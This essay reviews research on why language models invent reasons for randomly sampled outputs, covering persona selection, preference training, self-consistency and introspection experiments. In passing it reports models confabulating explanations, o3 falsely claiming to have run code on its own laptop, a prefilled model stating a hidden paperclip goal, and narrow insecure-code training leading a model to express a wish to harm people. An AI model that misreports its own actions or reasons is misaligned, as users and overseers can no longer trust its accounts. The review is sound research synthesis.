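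Author inference uses a word as evidence about whether the writer meant it. Suppose one word in a hundred is a slip. At a given point, a writer who slips might produce "scarf" with probability 0.001, and a writer who means what they write might produce it with probability 0.000001. By Bayes' rule, the chance that "scarf" was a slip is about 0.91. Now suppose, with the same slip rate, that a slip produces any of ten numbers with equal probability and a writer who means what they write produces 3 with probability 0.2. If the number is 3, the chance that it was a slip is about 0.005. The same reasoning therefore leads to an apology for "scarf" and a reason for 3, without using any information about how either one got into the text.

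Cetoli's word-replacement experiment only partly fits the explanation from training text, since most replies did not explain the intruding word at all and one presented it as playful. People sometimes pass off a mistake as a joke, so the playful reply may also come from training text. This flexibility is a weakness, because if apologies, jokes and reasons all occur in human writing, the explanation is compatible with almost any reply unless it also predicts how often each should appear.

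The two versions of the explanation lead to different predictions about implausible words. If models have only learned to answer "why" with "because", they should give reasons for implausible words about as readily as for plausible ones. If they infer an author who meant the word, they should give reasons less often as the word becomes harder to see as intentional. An experimenter could test this by inserting words that fit progressively worse and asking the same open question about each. Shkolnikov's experiment cannot distinguish between the two versions because its required opening prevents the model from apologizing.

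### Predictions for base models and other speakers

If training text is the main source of the habit, base models, which have not been trained as assistants, should already have it. When a base model continues a dialogue in which one person says 3 and another asks why, it should often supply a reason. This should depend heavily on the kind of document, with reasons given for the 3 in an interview or a novel but hardly ever in a table of dice rolls or a log from a random number generator. Post-training might change the tone or frequency of the reasons, but it would not be their source.

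The explanation also predicts that a model will explain its own words and anyone else's in much the same way. Suppose a transcript shows a woman named Anna saying 3, and the user asks the model why she said it. The model would infer her reason the same way it infers its own, so it should give a reason for her 3 about as often as for its own, provided that the surrounding text describes both speakers equally well. If it defends its own 3 much more often, something must have led it to treat the assistant's words differently, most likely post-training. The model should also give the same reasons for a prefilled 3 as for a sampled one.

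Training text no longer comes only from people, which complicates any test on base models. Ortega and colleagues noted in 2021 that the web already contained text by language models, and they warned that training a model on its own output would confirm its delusions. A recent base model may have been trained on many conversations in which a chatbot justified a randomly drawn answer. If it writes such a justification, it could be imitating people or earlier assistants. Using a dialogue between two clearly human speakers, or a base model whose training data predate widespread chatbots, would reduce that ambiguity.

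## The explanation from the assistant persona

A base model's answer to "Why did you say 3?" should depend heavily on the document it is continuing. An assistant model almost always continues the same kind of document, a conversation between a user and one particular character. If post-training makes that character someone who has a reason for everything, giving a reason could become the standard reply instead of one of several.

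### How training could reward a reason

In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train the network only on the assistant's turns, with the user's turns as context, so at this stage it learns how one character replies. Some example conversations may include questions such as "Why did you pick that title?" If a person wrote the assistant's turns, that person probably did pick the title for a reason and could describe it truthfully. The network learns to answer the same way about titles that its decoder will draw at random, so its answers can be inaccurate even if the examples were accurate.

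Preference training could then strengthen the habit. Suppose a rater compares two replies to "why 3?", one that gives a thoughtful reason and one that admits to no particular reason. The first may look more helpful, and the rater cannot check the reason because nothing in the conversation records how the model produced the number. This explanation assumes that raters favour the reply with a reason. To test that directly, researchers could show raters pairs of replies that differ only in whether they give a reason, and count which ones they choose.

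Even a slight preference could have a large effect. In a common form of preference training, each reply y gets a reward r(y), and the difference between two rewards reflects how often raters prefer one reply to the other. Training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal end point is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

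Suppose raters prefer the reason to the plain admission 60 percent of the time. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the reward difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of giving a reason by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 58, and a model that initially gave reasons half the time would end up giving them 98 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, it would reach only 69 percent. Real training stops short of this end point, and the reward may not capture such a small preference. If raters instead preferred the plain admission 60 percent of the time, training with β = 0.1 would reduce reasons to about 2 percent.

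Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming is less likely to have a direct effect, because a grader that checks only whether the code runs never scores an answer to "Why did you choose 3?"

### One character out of many

Training could also produce the habit without any examples about random numbers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters likely to have given that reply become more probable, just as saying "3" made it more probable that the speaker was attached to that number. Unlike that update, which happened within one conversation, training changes the network and so affects every later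 conversation.

Marks and colleagues use the account to explain why narrow training can have broad effects. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance saying that the United States had 38 states. In another, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people. When the researchers changed the training requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, the broad change did not occur. The code was much the same, but writing insecure code on request is not evidence that the author is malicious.

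The account implies that examples with tidy reasons for choosing titles and recipes also suggest a character, a thoughtful professional who considers things before speaking. Such a person would normally have a reason for picking 3 as well, so the network would give a reason for a sampled 3 because that fits the character.

Some documented cases come close to this. Marks and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes while using it, such as copying out a number incorrectly. A person could make that mistake, but o3 had no laptop. They also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words to the effect that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that any part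 of its training had encouraged such a goal. The inserted words implied that there was a goal, and the model supplied one that suits a fictional AI.

The paperclip case shows that the selected character doesn't have to explain itself as a human would. An AI character could just as well answer that it had generated a random number, and some fictional computers talk like that. So whether the persona account predicts that the model will give a reason for answering 3 depends on which traits post-training has selected.

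The persona account also leaves open how much the developers intended. In its short summary, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* concedes "some truth" to the natural guess that developers train assistants to act like humans, since the company trains Claude to respond warmly. But Marks and colleagues know of no way that Claude's training directly rewards its expressions of distress or joy. They think these appear because the network models the Assistant as humanlike. If the same is true of the reasons models give for their outputs, raters may never have preferred them, and the habit of giving them comes from the training text, through a character that post-training selected. The persona account then overlaps with the explanation from training text.

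### Standing by an answer labelled as its own

A character with reasons should also stand by its own answers more than by someone else's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two latitudes, then received a second message that offered advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The model could see its first answer in half the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

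Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. For o1-preview, the figures were 42.6 and 18.1 percent. The gap between the two rates was 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 points for GPT-4o.

The condition without advice is the most relevant to accidental outputs. All the models sampled at temperature 1, and Kumaran and colleagues attribute changes in this condition to the random draw and to small differences in the prompt. GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7 percent when they were visible. Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer. Many of these answers could easily have come out differently, but the models rarely changed them once they were in the text.

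Simple copying does not explain this. When the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that answer in 74.5 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent when it saw its real answer. However, a wrong answer about even numbers is easy to detect, as is "scarf" in the middle of a sentence. The latitude questions are more like the 3, since either option looks plausible.

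In a further experiment, the second message attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model changed the answer 31.3 percent of the time when it was hidden and 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency, because it disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model.

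That result favours the persona explanation over a general tendency to agree with earlier text, but the comparison changed more than the label, because the message also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown. A reader who trusted the assistant and knew nothing about the other model would also treat their answers differently, even with no wish to be consistent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that produced it. This is close to the mistake Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own random draw as the choice of a well-informed expert.

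The experiment measures whether a model keeps an answer, not whether it claims to have had a reason for it. It also included no base models, so it cannot show that post-training produced the effect. Post-training may even weaken the effect. When the advice contradicted a visible answer, GPT-4o switched 83.8 percent of the time, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, which would also fit Wu's results on sycophancy.

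### Being told that it chose

Like the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment, people who write an essay against their own view often move towards the position they argued for, especially if they believe they were free to refuse. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) repeated this procedure with GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral essay on the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge when rating Putin on four questions.

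In the larger of two studies, with 900 runs, half of the requests simply ordered the essay. The others told the model that it could freely choose which kind to write, but added that one kind would be more useful. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

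The essay shifted the ratings in both conditions, but the gap between the favourable and critical essays was about a third wider when the request mentioned free choice. This effect of choice was weaker for critical essays, and was not statistically significant there when the researchers used only the numerical ratings. They also had Claude 3.5 judge the essays' quality, and differences in quality did not explain the effect.

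Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that a favourable essay might simply make favourable text more likely afterwards. But they argue that this effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice, and conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of a human self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject this reasoning in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that any effect in a language model works through the text in front of it, so "the context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis". In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data contradict the criticism.

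Author inference could explain why choice matters without assuming that the network has a self. Suppose half of all writers admire Putin. If someone orders a favourable essay about him, admirers and critics both write it, so a reader learns nothing about the writer's opinion. If writers may choose, perhaps 90 percent of admirers but only 30 percent of critics agree to write one. The probability that the writer of a favourable essay is an admirer then rises from 0.50 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A network that had learned this pattern from human text would rate Putin more highly after a "free" essay, even with no training as an assistant. Author inference does not explain the large shift after ordered essays. The simple carry-over is a better candidate for that.

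The study shows that merely describing an output as freely chosen can make the later text fit that description better. A user who asks "why did you choose 3?" also describes the output as a choice, on a smaller scale. The study does not show that post-training causes the effect, and it tested only one model, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### What models write after a revealed mistake

If post-training shapes how assistants explain themselves, different companies' assistants should explain the same thing differently. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) has data on this, though it was not the study's main subject. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and several models usually assigned it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the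 correct ages and asked the model what had led to its original assignments.

| Model | Explanations | Opened with thanks | Mentioned stereotypes | Accuracy in the basic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 0 | 18 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 0 | 10 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 114 | 0 | 16 | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 113 | 0 | 5 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 114 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 114 | 108 | 68 | 23% |

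DeepSeek V4 began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which no other model did. It also mentioned stereotypes in 60 percent of its explanations. The number of mistakes does not explain the difference in wording. DeepSeek V4 made more mistakes than most of the other models, but GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, never opened with thanks and mentioned stereotypes only twice.

A trained house style is a plausible explanation, because such a regular opening looks more like a learned formula than a response to a particular error. But Lee did not test where the differences came from. The six models also differ in their original training text, which may include conversations with earlier assistants, and Lee did not compare them with base versions. The counts come from a keyword search, which cannot distinguish an admission of stereotyping from another use of the word.

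Self-criticism was also a poor guide to performance. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, yet in the basic task it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence, which averaged 88 percent. Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a readout of how the model reached its judgement. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of the 603 explanations. If post-training did shape these replies, it seems to have taught the models to accept responsibility. That is a good policy after a real error, but it would also lead a model to take responsibility for the result of a random draw, which it did not decide.

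### Training that discourages invented reasons

The same methods could train an assistant to admit that it had no reason. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asked the model to be transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. If raters and graders apply such a rule to questions like "why 3?", an honest "no particular reason" should score higher than an invented rationale. But they would have to recognise that the rationale was invented, which is hard when it is plausible.

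Marks and colleagues give a further reason to avoid training on convenient falsehoods. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its hidden instructions confidential. The developer could train it to reply either that it does not know what they are or that it cannot reveal them. The first reply is false, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would select a character more willing to lie. Training on invented rationales might have a similar effect if the network represents them as false. If it represents them as sincere, the training would instead select a character who is honestly mistaken about itself.

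A developer could also add a new kind of character to the training text. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to do this, because traits such as being comfortable without a lasting memory rarely appear in fiction. A character who calmly says that one of its words came from a random draw must be at least as rare. Experiments they cite suggest that descriptions alone can change behaviour. After researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, the model answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Documents stating that an assistant's words are sampled might similarly change how the assistant explains a sampled 3.

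Some evidence suggests that training can make assistants less ready to claim knowledge they lack. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the exam answers in 15 sessions, sometimes stating that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text. GPT-4o, released by the same company about two years earlier, never declined. Lee considers this consistent with deliberate training but notes that DeepSeek V4, also a newer model, never declined either. However, declining to guess a stranger's age is different from declining to explain one's own words.

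### Changing the role, the instructions and the training stage

If the persona produces the habit, a model in the transcript test described earlier should defend the 3 more often when the assistant gives it than when Anna does. The transcript would have to make both speakers seem equally reliable, to avoid the problem in the change-of-mind study.

The system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation, should have a similar effect. Reasons for the 3 should become rare if it describes the assistant as a program that rolls dice, and more frequent and elaborate if it describes an opinionated art critic. Explanations of the same word might also change over a long conversation. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant, and found that emotional conversations moved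 models away from the Assistant end of it. Author inference also predicts that explanations will change somewhat with the description of the speaker, so these tests would need to show an effect specific to the assistant's role.

Comparing training stages is more informative, because the two versions of the persona explanation predict different results there. If preference training rewards giving reasons, models should give them markedly more often after that stage, even if they could already write fluent assistant dialogue. If post-training mainly selects a character that the base model could already write, a base model should show much of the habit as soon as its text introduces that character. Askell and colleagues introduced such a character in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. If a base model prompted this way, with no preference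 training, gives reasons for a random 3 about as often as the finished assistant does, preference training cannot be the main source of the habit.

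## The explanation from a missing concept of sampling

The model could get a reason for the 3 from its training text or from the assistant persona. Neither source fully explains why it doesn't give the accurate answer, that 3 came up by chance. Perhaps this is because models have never learned that a decoder samples their words.

This explanation can mean three things. A model might have no concept of sampling at all. It might understand that language models in general sample their outputs, but not apply this to the words in its own turn. Or it might apply the concept but lack evidence about a particular word, so that it could not tell whether 3 was unlikely or almost certain.

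The claim that models have no concept of sampling is false if taken literally. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually replied that it had none, and in the published example it added that "traditional language models" do. The model could describe temperature but did not apply the concept to itself. When told that it was a language model with a temperature, it correctly explained how high and low settings differ and correctly judged its own to be low. At a high setting, it answered the same prompt by again denying that it directly had such a parameter. These replies date from late 2024, and newer models may answer differently.

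Models can also describe a distribution that their own answers do not follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. It may have been mostly repeating the request, but it also did well when asked to list many example answers in the right proportions within one reply.

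### Why training may not connect the concept to the model's own words

In pretraining, the text always supplies the next token. The network computes probabilities, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that stands at position t in the document. The decoder plays no part. If an interview contains a 3, the formula treats it the same way whether the speaker liked the number, rolled a die or copied it from a chatbot. Articles about temperature are in the training text too, so the network can learn how sampling works, but it learns this as it learns about tides. During pretraining it has no words of its own to which the fact could apply. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't change this, because the example conversations supply the assistant's tokens as well.

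Reinforcement learning is different because the model generates the replies itself. The basic policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which training changes the network:

∇J = E[ A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the average reward, aₜ is the token drawn at step t, sₜ is the text before it, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave that token. A is the advantage, which is how much better the reply scored than expected, and E is the average over many sampled replies. The network is called the "policy", and the formula treats each token the decoder draws as the policy's action. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a common version in which the model generates a group of replies to the same prompt and training compares each reply's reward with the others'.

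Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem and the reply has an advantage of 1. The decoder drew one token with a probability of 0.95 and another, which happened to lead to the solution, with a probability of 0.02. The same advantage multiplies the gradient term for each token. At temperature 1, the derivative of log π with respect to the drawn token's own score is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so the gradient is 0.05 for the likely token's score and 0.98 for the unlikely token's score. The unlikely token therefore gets about 20 times as much reinforcement, and the formula does not include the random value that selected it.

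This is a sensible way to improve replies. If the unlikely token helped only by coincidence, it will lead to worse replies in other samples, which will lower its score again. But the procedure works even if the network never represents that the token was drawn at random.

Reinforcement learning does expose the network to errors introduced by sampling. A reply that contains a mistake and then corrects it can still earn the full reward, so training can teach a model to check its earlier words. The reward is the same whether the mistake was an improbable draw or the token the network rated highest. A model could therefore become good at noticing errors while gaining nothing from distinguishing those caused by sampling from those in its own predictions.

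### Judging temperature from a sentence

Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants, use that sentence as evidence of whether its temperature was high or low, and finish with the word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered HIGH.

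They count these correct answers as a minimal form of introspection, which they define as requiring an accurate report of an internal state and a causal process linking the state to the report. Here, the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model then reasons about that style. They offer the replies as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could do the same by reading the sentence. They compare the model to a sleeping patient whose temperature someone takes. If the patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, most people would not call that introspection. Their definition of introspection requires a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

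Their first study repeated the elephant test with four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game. They ran each of the nine requests three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, producing 567 sentences per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the temperature actually was.

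The second study used only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. It compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of models that saw only the request and the finished sentence. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged another model's, and neither kind of judgement was better than chance.

The two groups disagree partly about what "introspection" means, and no experiment will settle that. But the chance-level accuracy is also evidence against the method Comșa and Shanahan describe. When the requests varied more, the style of a single sentence depended too much on the request to reveal the temperature.

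A network that could compare the sampled words with its own scores would do much better. With the invented probabilities from the opening exchange, the most likely answer has a probability of 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.23 at temperature 2. If a sentence had ten positions like that and the decoder picked the most likely token at seven of them, the evidence would favour the lower temperature by (0.69 / 0.23)⁷ × (0.31 / 0.77)³, or about 140 to 1. Many tokens in real sentences have no plausible alternative, so the comparison would need more words. Since the four models did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences, they were probably not making this comparison.

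Temperature is also easier for a model to infer, because it affects the choice of every word, whereas the random value used to pick a single word never enters the network. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if outsiders cannot reliably recover it from the text but the model can, because its internal states encode it. The paper lists the sampling process as an example of an internal state, which is true of the whole system but not of the network.

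### Reading its own probabilities

A model could fully answer "why 3?" only if it knew roughly how likely the 3 was. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether the answers of 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, reflect the models' own probabilities.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The second measure came from asking the model questions, such as which sentence is better English, and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct measurements better than they match another model's.

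A model could also pass that test because it resembles itself more than it resembles an unrelated model. The study therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random seed used to start training. A model with special access to itself should still predict itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model.

None of the models showed such an advantage. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to make the comparison useful, the correlation between answers and direct measurements never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models about as well as its own. In a second experiment, the models had to say which of two words better continued a text. They showed no such advantage there either, across 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random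 strings of words.

The result is only indirect evidence about "why 3?", because a model could judge which sentence is better English from what it has learned about grammar, without consulting its own probabilities, even if it had access to them. Asking "how likely were you to write this sentence?" would be a more direct test. Still, the models did not spontaneously use their own probabilities where doing so would have made their answers more consistent.

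*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour. Across nine comparisons with measured behaviour, models' descriptions of themselves scored 0.04 on average, while a generic report scored 0.16. When the models received examples of their own measured history, their predictions scored 0.19, so a record in the conversation helped more than whatever access they had to themselves.

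The network may still contain the information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of OLMo 3 32B while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity could identify the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11.1 percent. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. That figure fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers introduced the disturbance a few layers later, so success on this task depends heavily on the set-up. A large artificial disturbance is also very different from the ordinary probability of a 3. But the early result shows that a network can contain information that the model fails to report.

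A model that has learned to say "it was chance" will often be wrong if it has no evidence about the particular word. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random number from 1 to 10, and it returned 7 in 97 percent of calls. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random with equal probability. The choices were so uneven that an attacker who knew the pattern would succeed 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent against a truly random guard. If such a model said it had picked at random, it would be repeating its instructions instead of describing its behaviour.

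Models do claim to have chosen at random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of tests for social bias, searched the answers of five models for words suggesting a random or undecided choice. It then applied a measure that should be near 50 percent if those answers were really random. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and test, the result was outside 45 to 55 percent. However, the search terms included "ambiguous" and "not sure", so many of these answers probably expressed doubt rather than a claim about chance.

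### Training models to report what drives their answers

Training can improve some kinds of self-report considerably. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions for 100 invented agents. One agent chose between flats, for example, and another between refrigerators. Each agent had a random weight, from −100 to 100, for each of five features, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. The models saw 50 example choices per agent but never the weights.

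The researchers then used 50 new choices per agent to work out the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For versions without the fine-tuning, which could only guess from common sense, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

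Next, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether the training improved reports about 100 new agents, for whom the models relied on whatever preferences they already associated with such a character. These are the correlations before and after the training in self-report:

| Weights that the model reported | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o mini before | GPT-4o mini after |
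|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from example choices | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already present in the model | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 for about 55 percent. The improvement carried over to preferences that the fine-tuning had not created, but Plunkett and colleagues tested only processes that involved weighing features against each other. They also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since learning to choose in a certain way might teach a model to describe itself as choosing that way.

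A model's tendency to answer 3 a fifth of the time is a stable property, much like the weight it gives to ceiling height. Developers can compute such probabilities exactly, so they could train the model to report them. The model needs no special access to add that a random draw then picked the 3, so it seems possible in principle to train it to give both parts of the answer.

Research on self-report, however, tends to avoid random sampling. Plunkett and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature zero. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model has to predict the first, second or third word of its own answer, and the request specifies temperature zero. At that setting, every question has a single correct answer. At temperature 1, the correct answer would often be a list of words with their probabilities. A model trained only on the temperature-zero task could learn that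 its words are always determined in advance.

Training a model on correct reports can also teach it the wrong way to produce them. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single artificial neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, many reports failed to follow the change, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the usual value from other signals, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Replacing values during training as well, and rewarding reports of the new value, largely fixed the problem, but the skill did not extend to neurons or layers absent from training.

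A model fine-tuned to answer "it was chance" could likewise do so without using its probabilities. It might learn to give that reply to every question about random numbers, even about the 17 to which Gemma 3 4B gave a probability of 0.9996. Researchers could test for this by altering the network's scores so that the same answer, 3, has a probability of 0.1 in some runs and 0.99 in others, and checking whether the explanation changes with the probability.

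Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model is told that its words are sampled, or trained to say so, and then asked why it gave a particular answer. Jang and colleagues came close with a request that named GPT-4o's bias before asking it to sample. The average distance between its answers and the target distribution stayed at 0.52, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. But this measures only the model's choices, and a sentence that fails to change those might still change how the model explains them.

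### Why a reason takes the place of "it was chance"

A model with no concept of sampling could still reply "no particular reason" or "it just came to me", as people do. Lacking the concept would keep it from attributing the output to sampling, but would not determine which reply it gives instead.

Suppose a fully informed speaker would give a reason in 50 percent of cases, say "no particular reason" in 30 percent and mention chance in 20 percent. If the speaker loses the concept of chance and the other replies keep their proportions, the share of reasons rises to 50 / 80, or 62.5 percent, an increase of only 12.5 percentage points. If a model gives reasons 95 percent of the time, something else must be making it favor reasons over admitting that it has none. Training text and the assistant persona are both candidates.

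In their other case study, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Ignorance of sampling could explain why the list contains no random draws, but not why the model claimed to have read aloud. Comșa and Shanahan attribute that claim to imitation of how people describe their writing.

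Two experiments could separate the three versions of the explanation. Researchers could show a model a 3 produced by another language model and ask why that model produced it. If it mentions chance there but gives a reason for its own 3, it has the concept and fails to apply it to itself. Researchers could also add a sentence to the system prompt stating that a decoder draws the assistant's words at random, and use an unrelated sentence of the same length as a control. If failure to apply the concept is the main cause, the model should give reasons much less often than with the control.

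That sentence would also hint at the answer the researchers want, so a drop in reasons would not be enough to support the explanation. The model should also mention chance often for a 3 with a probability of 0.2 and hardly ever for a 17 with a probability of 0.9996. If it mentions chance equally often for both, it is repeating the phrase without evidence about the particular word. If it calls the 3 random but adds that 7 would have been too predictable, the missing concept did not produce that reason.

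## The view that some claims of intention are accurate

Training text, the assistant persona and ignorance of sampling could each lead a model to claim that it chose a word deliberately, whether or not it did. According to the fourth view, some of these claims are true because the network often forms a rough plan of its output before the decoder samples any tokens, and a post-trained model sometimes uses that stored plan when a user asks about its intentions.

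A plan here means a pattern of internal activity that represents upcoming text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier studies that found such patterns. In one, a network's state before the first word of a reply indicated how long the reply would be. In another, Claude settled on the last word of a line of verse before it wrote the rest of the line. If a user asks whether Claude meant to end the line with that word, "yes" is a reasonable answer.

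But a correct answer doesn't show that the model used its plan. If someone inserts "bread" as the reply to a sentence about a clock, the model could deny that it intended the word simply because the word doesn't fit. To find out whether the model used its plan, an experimenter has to change the plan and keep the text the same.

### The forced-word experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a technique called concept injection on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for the same request with 100 other words in place of "bread". The remaining pattern represents bread. Adding it to the model's activity at a chosen layer makes the model behave as if it were processing the concept of bread, although the word appears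 nowhere in the text.

In the experiment, the user's message gave a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it brought to mind. Lindsey filled in the assistant's reply with a random word. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer claimed the word as intended. Lindsey uses the term "apology rate" for the share of answers that disown the word.

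The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Without injection, models typically said, correctly, that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of the forced word while the model processed the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often. It now tended to say that it had meant "bread", although the text of the conversation was identical.

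Lindsey used two controls to narrow down the cause. One injected the concept of a different, random word, to check that the effect did not come from the disturbance itself. The other injected the matching concept after the forced word, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant to say it. This later injection did not produce a similar effect. The concept had to be present before the word, where a plan to say it would have been, so having the concept active while answering was not enough to make the model accept "bread" as intended.

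The effect also depended on the layer where the concept was injected, and it peaked slightly past the halfway point of Opus 4.1. In a separate test, where the model had to notice and name an injected concept, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through. Injecting the concept at that layer had no effect on whether the model claimed it had intended the forced word. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether a thought matches their output.

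Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects of the Claude models in the study, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Lindsey cautiously compared each model's apology rate with whichever control had fewer apologies. But the comparison also used each model's best combination of layer and injection strength, and picking the best of many settings somewhat exaggerates the effect. The models differed in many ways, so the ranking does not show why the Opus models were more sensitive.

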